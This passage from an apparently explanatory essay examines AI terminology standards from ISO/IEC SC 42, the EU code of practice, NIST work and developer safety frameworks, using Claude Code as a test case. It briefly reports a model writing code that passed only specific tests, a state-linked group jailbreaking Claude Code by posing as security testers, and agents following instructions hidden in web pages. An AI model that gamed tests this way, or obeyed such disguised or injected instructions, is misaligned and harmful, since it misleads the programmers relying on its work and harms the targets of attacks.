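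|---|---|---|
| Generative AI system | An AI system based on techniques and models that "aim to generate new content" | "New content" includes old information in new words |
| Foundation model | An AI model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, "a wide range of tasks" | No minimum for "wide" |
| Large language model | A model that "encodes the functioning of natural language" with many parameters | No minimum for "many" |
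| Prompt | Input that gives "overarching instructions on how to process the input" | "Input" means both the instructions and the material |
| Token | A unit that a model "treats as semantically meaningful" | Many tokens are fragments of words |

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality", which is about as vague as SC 42's "a wide range of tasks". In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission added an indicative threshold of 10²³ computing operations in training, together with the ability to generate language, images or video. A developer can work out whether its model passes that threshold. But a number dates quickly, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing. SC 42's wording will probably last longer, but it is less useful to anyone who has to decide whether a rule applies.

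The draft also describes AI alignment, in an explanatory clause rather than among its defined terms, as the effort to ensure that the use and outcomes of AI systems match "the values and expectations of humans". It doesn't specify which humans, and the definition of trustworthiness has the same gap. The draft describes "safety alignment" as the part of alignment that implements safeguards within a system and its use. A filter that stops a chatbot from giving out bomb recipes would count as safety alignment, even if the model would supply them without the filter.

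In the draft, a note to "foundation model" cites self-supervised learning as entry 3.3.20, but that number belongs to "large language model", and self-supervised learning is 3.3.22. The drafters probably added or moved entries late and missed the cross-reference.

### What counts as an AI agent

None of the 17 entries defines an AI agent, possibly because the 2022 edition already defines one as an "automated entity" that senses its surroundings, responds to them and acts to achieve "its goals". The contents list published by ISO/IEC also includes a clause on agents.

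That definition resembles the one in AI textbooks, which is much older than chatbots. It covers a robot vacuum cleaner that turns around at the top of the stairs and, on a broad reading of "senses", a program that repairs a company's software. A rule for such programs that used this definition would also apply to the vacuum cleaner.

The definition also fits awkwardly with the same standard's definition of an AI system. An AI agent pursues "its goals", while an AI system generates outputs for "a given set of human-defined objectives". The vacuum cleaner's goals are the objectives people gave it, but an agent that finishes its repairs and starts on a program nobody mentioned may be pursuing a goal that no human defined.

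ISO/IEC registered a second amendment to the vocabulary on 26 October 2025, while national bodies were still voting on the first. The project belongs to SC 42's working group on foundational standards. It is titled only "Amendment 2", and the public entries give no scope. A project to adopt the amendment as a European standard began under JTC 21 on 16 December.

A day after registering Amendment 2 to the vocabulary, ISO registered a companion amendment to its machine learning framework, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML) — Amendment 2*. The vocabulary's first amendment also had a companion in that framework, with the same target dates. The vocabulary's Amendment 2 may therefore cover another technology that affects both documents. Agents would fit, but so would several other subjects.

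SC 42's own plans gave agents a fairly low priority. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) gives examples of what its groups intended to work on:

- within 12 months, data management for "agentic AI";
- within 36 months, identifying possible projects on AI agents;
- in five years or more, testing machine learning systems that continue to learn, and a "potential AGI related topic". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.)

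The parent committee's published highlights from its May 2026 meeting include a new group to coordinate work on the metaverse but nothing on AI agents (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). The committee did start a member survey on future work, open until 21 August.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has taken a more direct approach. Its project, *Terms and definitions related to AI agents in future networks*, is due to finish by the third quarter of 2027. The ITU started it because several of its projects used inconsistent terms for agents. Supporters include China Telecom and China Unicom. The definitions will apply to telecommunications networks, so the project may add another definition without replacing SC 42's.

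IEEE has an older definition of an agent from FIPA, an organisation it took over in 2005 that wrote standards for how software agents exchange messages. FIPA described an agent as a computational process that carries out an application's autonomous, communicating functions. This fits today's software agents better than a definition based on sensing, but it depends on the word "autonomous", which SC 42 defines much more narrowly.

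### Four assumptions and a coding agent

The standards also rely on assumptions about what an AI product is. Claude Code, a programming agent that Anthropic released in 2025, is a useful test of these assumptions. A programmer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent reads and edits the project's files, runs commands and checks the results. It usually asks permission for riskier steps unless the programmer has turned that off.

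#### People set the objectives

The programmer asks the agent to make a failing test pass, so the objective is "human-defined" and the definition of an AI system fits. But Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the first version, described it sometimes writing code that handled only the particular tests instead of solving the general problem. Such code gives the programmer the passing test she literally asked for but not the working program she wanted.

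The definition still applies in such a case, but it has no term for the difference between what the user typed and what she meant. The draft amendment's passage on alignment would help because it refers to people's expectations. Claude Code can also start subordinate agents and write their instructions. Those agents' objectives come from a person only indirectly, and as the steps in between increase, "human-defined" explains less about what an agent is doing.

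#### The maker knows the intended use

Several definitions depend on someone's intentions. SC 42 defines trust as confidence that a system will behave "as intended", and defines autonomy partly by the system's "intended domain of use". A general-purpose model resembles the multi-purpose computer chip, which is a poor candidate for IEEE 7000.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was helping a security company test defences. Security companies legally perform the same steps for their clients. A description of intended use that listed only actions therefore couldn't separate the two cases, which differed in who was asking and whether the target had agreed.

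The assumption holds much better for a finished application. A hospital that uses the same kind of model only to summarise doctors' letters can state the intended use in one sentence, test the model for that use and block most other requests.

#### The system has a fixed boundary

Programmers can connect Claude Code to databases, web browsers and other services. If a company tests the agent and an employee later connects it to the payroll, the agent can do damage that the test could not have revealed, even though the model has not changed. Text from outside can also change the agent's behaviour. For example, it may follow instructions hidden in a web page, which then in effect become part of its prompt.

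*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* defines the system under evaluation as the whole product in use, including its prompts, tools, interfaces and safeguards. It scores an agent on complete sequences of actions, not just on its final answer. An agent whose rate of unsafe actions reaches 20 per cent gets the lowest band for safety, however well it does on other safety tests. A score below 80 per cent for seeking confirmation limits the agent's band for oversight.

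Evaluators could use this approach with SC 42's vocabulary if they record what they included in the system. A company that added a connection would then have a new system to evaluate. This is accurate, but repeated testing is expensive, so most companies would need a rule for which new connections are important enough to require another test. The framework still needs trials in real use.

#### One organisation is responsible

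The vocabulary relies less on this assumption than the standards that use its terms. ISO/IEC 22989 lists several roles, including provider, producer, customer and partner, and ISO/IEC 12792 lets one company document a model and another document the product built on it. But an auditor certifies one organisation's management system, and a harmonised standard on quality management is mainly about the provider.

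Anthropic trains the model behind Claude Code, but Amazon or Google may run it on their computers. A third company may have written the tool that connects it to a database, and the programmer who approves a command may work for a fourth. If Claude Code deletes customer records, investigators can use a good log to find the command that deleted them, but not to determine who should compensate the customers.

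The assumption still holds for a small firm that builds its own model and sells it for one purpose. The other three assumptions would probably hold for that firm too, since SC 42 wrote its early documents when many AI products were built and sold this way.

### Faster routes

#### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May. Independent experts wrote it over about ten months, with comments from around a thousand participants.

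The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These are far more specific than anything in ISO/IEC 22989. But signatories still define their own risk levels and justify which ones they accept. Bias standards leave the same kind of decision to the makers of hiring software.

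The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has less agreement behind it than a standard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under ISO and IEC rules, a determined objection from two important developers might have delayed or weakened the text. The Commission could go ahead without their full support, and both companies still have to comply with the AI Act.

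#### NIST's drafts and work on agents

NIST has tried to speed up the early stages of standards work. Its 2024 plan sorted subjects by whether the science was ready. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) reports that the plan listed terminology, testing and incident response as urgent and ready for standards, and techniques for explaining how a model works as needing more research first.

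In 2025, NIST started a "zero drafts" pilot. NIST staff collect comments, write a preliminary text and give it to a standards body, which can then develop it under its own rules. The first subjects included documentation and testing. The process could save a committee the months it spends on a first draft, and let people who can't afford to attend meetings comment early. But a zero draft can't shorten an argument over a word if the committee reopens that argument. In early 2026, NIST also began an initiative on standards for AI agents, covering their security and how they work with other systems.

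#### AI safety institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced models. Fort argues that they should help write standards, because they have technical experts and government authority. The proposal compares three groups of countries:

| Who cooperates | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, Japan and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
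| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A broad membership like SC 42's | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

Fort's ratings are judgements, not measurements. A "low" rating for expertise seems harsh for a subcommittee with so many experts, though only a few may have worked on the most advanced models. The rating for responsiveness is easier to defend, since ISO and IEC committees wait for members to propose projects and usually leave years between revisions.

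Fort wants the institutes to take part in all three groups, so that the results stay consistent. That depends on governments keeping the institutes and their purpose stable. In 2025, the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American institute's new name at least suggests that the government wants it to work on standards.

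#### Developers' own frameworks

A developer can write a safety framework fastest because it needs nobody else's consent. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three link safeguards to dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give substantial help with making a biological weapon, and so they define thresholds that SC 42 has not tried to define.

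However, the companies use different names and thresholds, and each can change its own. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A developer may have good reasons for such a change, but a standards committee would have had to circulate the new wording and answer comments on it.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

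Some large developers use both their own frameworks and SC 42's management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Amazon Web Services announced certification for four of its services in November 2024. Google Cloud followed in December and Anthropic in January 2025. Microsoft announced certification for its 365 Copilot products later that year.

A certificate under the standard means that an outside auditor examined how an organisation manages its AI work and found that it met the requirements. For example, the auditor checks that someone is responsible for AI risks, that the organisation assesses how its systems affect people, and that it corrects problems it finds. The certificate also has a scope, so a customer should check whether it covers the product they want to buy.

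An auditor's certificate gives some assurance that a developer looked for problems and that somebody had to sign off on its decision about the risks, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. A developer could follow a good process and still miss a dangerous ability in its tests, or find it and accept the risk under its own criteria. The certificate is somewhat useful to a hospital choosing between two suppliers, but it is weak evidence about rare and catastrophic risks.

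The quality of the audit matters too. Amazon, Google and Anthropic had announced their certificates before SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, in July 2025. According to SC 42, the standard adds to the general rules for certification bodies and is meant to ensure that auditors have specialised knowledge of AI. Product certification schemes can also use it, and SC 42 has set up a joint group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment to work on schemes for AI systems. A buyer would learn more from a certificate for an agent itself, with its tools and permissions, than from one for the company that made it.

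### Is consensus too slow for frontier AI?

The vocabulary makes it easy to argue against consensus. SC 42 planned to spend three years on an amendment about generative AI, and developers were already selling agents by the time national bodies voted on it. The draft carefully defines generative adversarial networks, a technique from 2014. It mentions software tools as a way to retrieve data, but tools that let an agent delete a file or send a payment raise quite different problems.

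The consensus rules only partly explain the delay. The enquiry vote on the amendment began well ahead of schedule, so the working group can evidently draft quickly when it wants to. SC 42 also chose to put possible projects on agents in the 36-month column, though no procedure required this. ISO and IEC could have issued an early definition in a publicly available specification, which needs only a simple majority.

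Defenders of consensus can reply that general standards don't need to keep up with every product. They can point to the 2019 definition of trustworthiness, which researchers now apply to agents. ISO/IEC 42001 also does not depend on a particular technology. A company that follows it has to assess its risks, record its decisions and correct its mistakes for agents as well as chatbots.

A definition that lasts may still not be enough for an evaluator. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* had to set its own limit on unsafe actions, because the standards and governance frameworks it draws on typically don't provide a unified set of measurements for language models and agents.

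The other defence is that texts written quickly lack wide agreement. Meta could refuse to sign the EU code, and OpenAI can revise its framework alone. SC 42 had 49 voting members in 2025, including the United States and China, and a definition they all accept is harder for any one company to abandon. Wide agreement matters most where countries need to understand each other, such as on what to report after an accident with an AI agent. SC 42 has begun work on reporting AI incidents, and the reports will be hard to compare if one country counts an agent's unauthorised payment as an incident and another does not.

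Wide agreement on a definition is less valuable if it comes after the decisions that depend on it. Developers already have to decide how much access to give an agent and when it must ask permission, and they cannot wait for a committee to vote on terminology. A slow committee is better suited to defining words such as "harm", "incident" and "provider", which do not have to change with each model. Tests and thresholds for dangerous abilities need an institution that can revise them in months and does not sell the models it tests.
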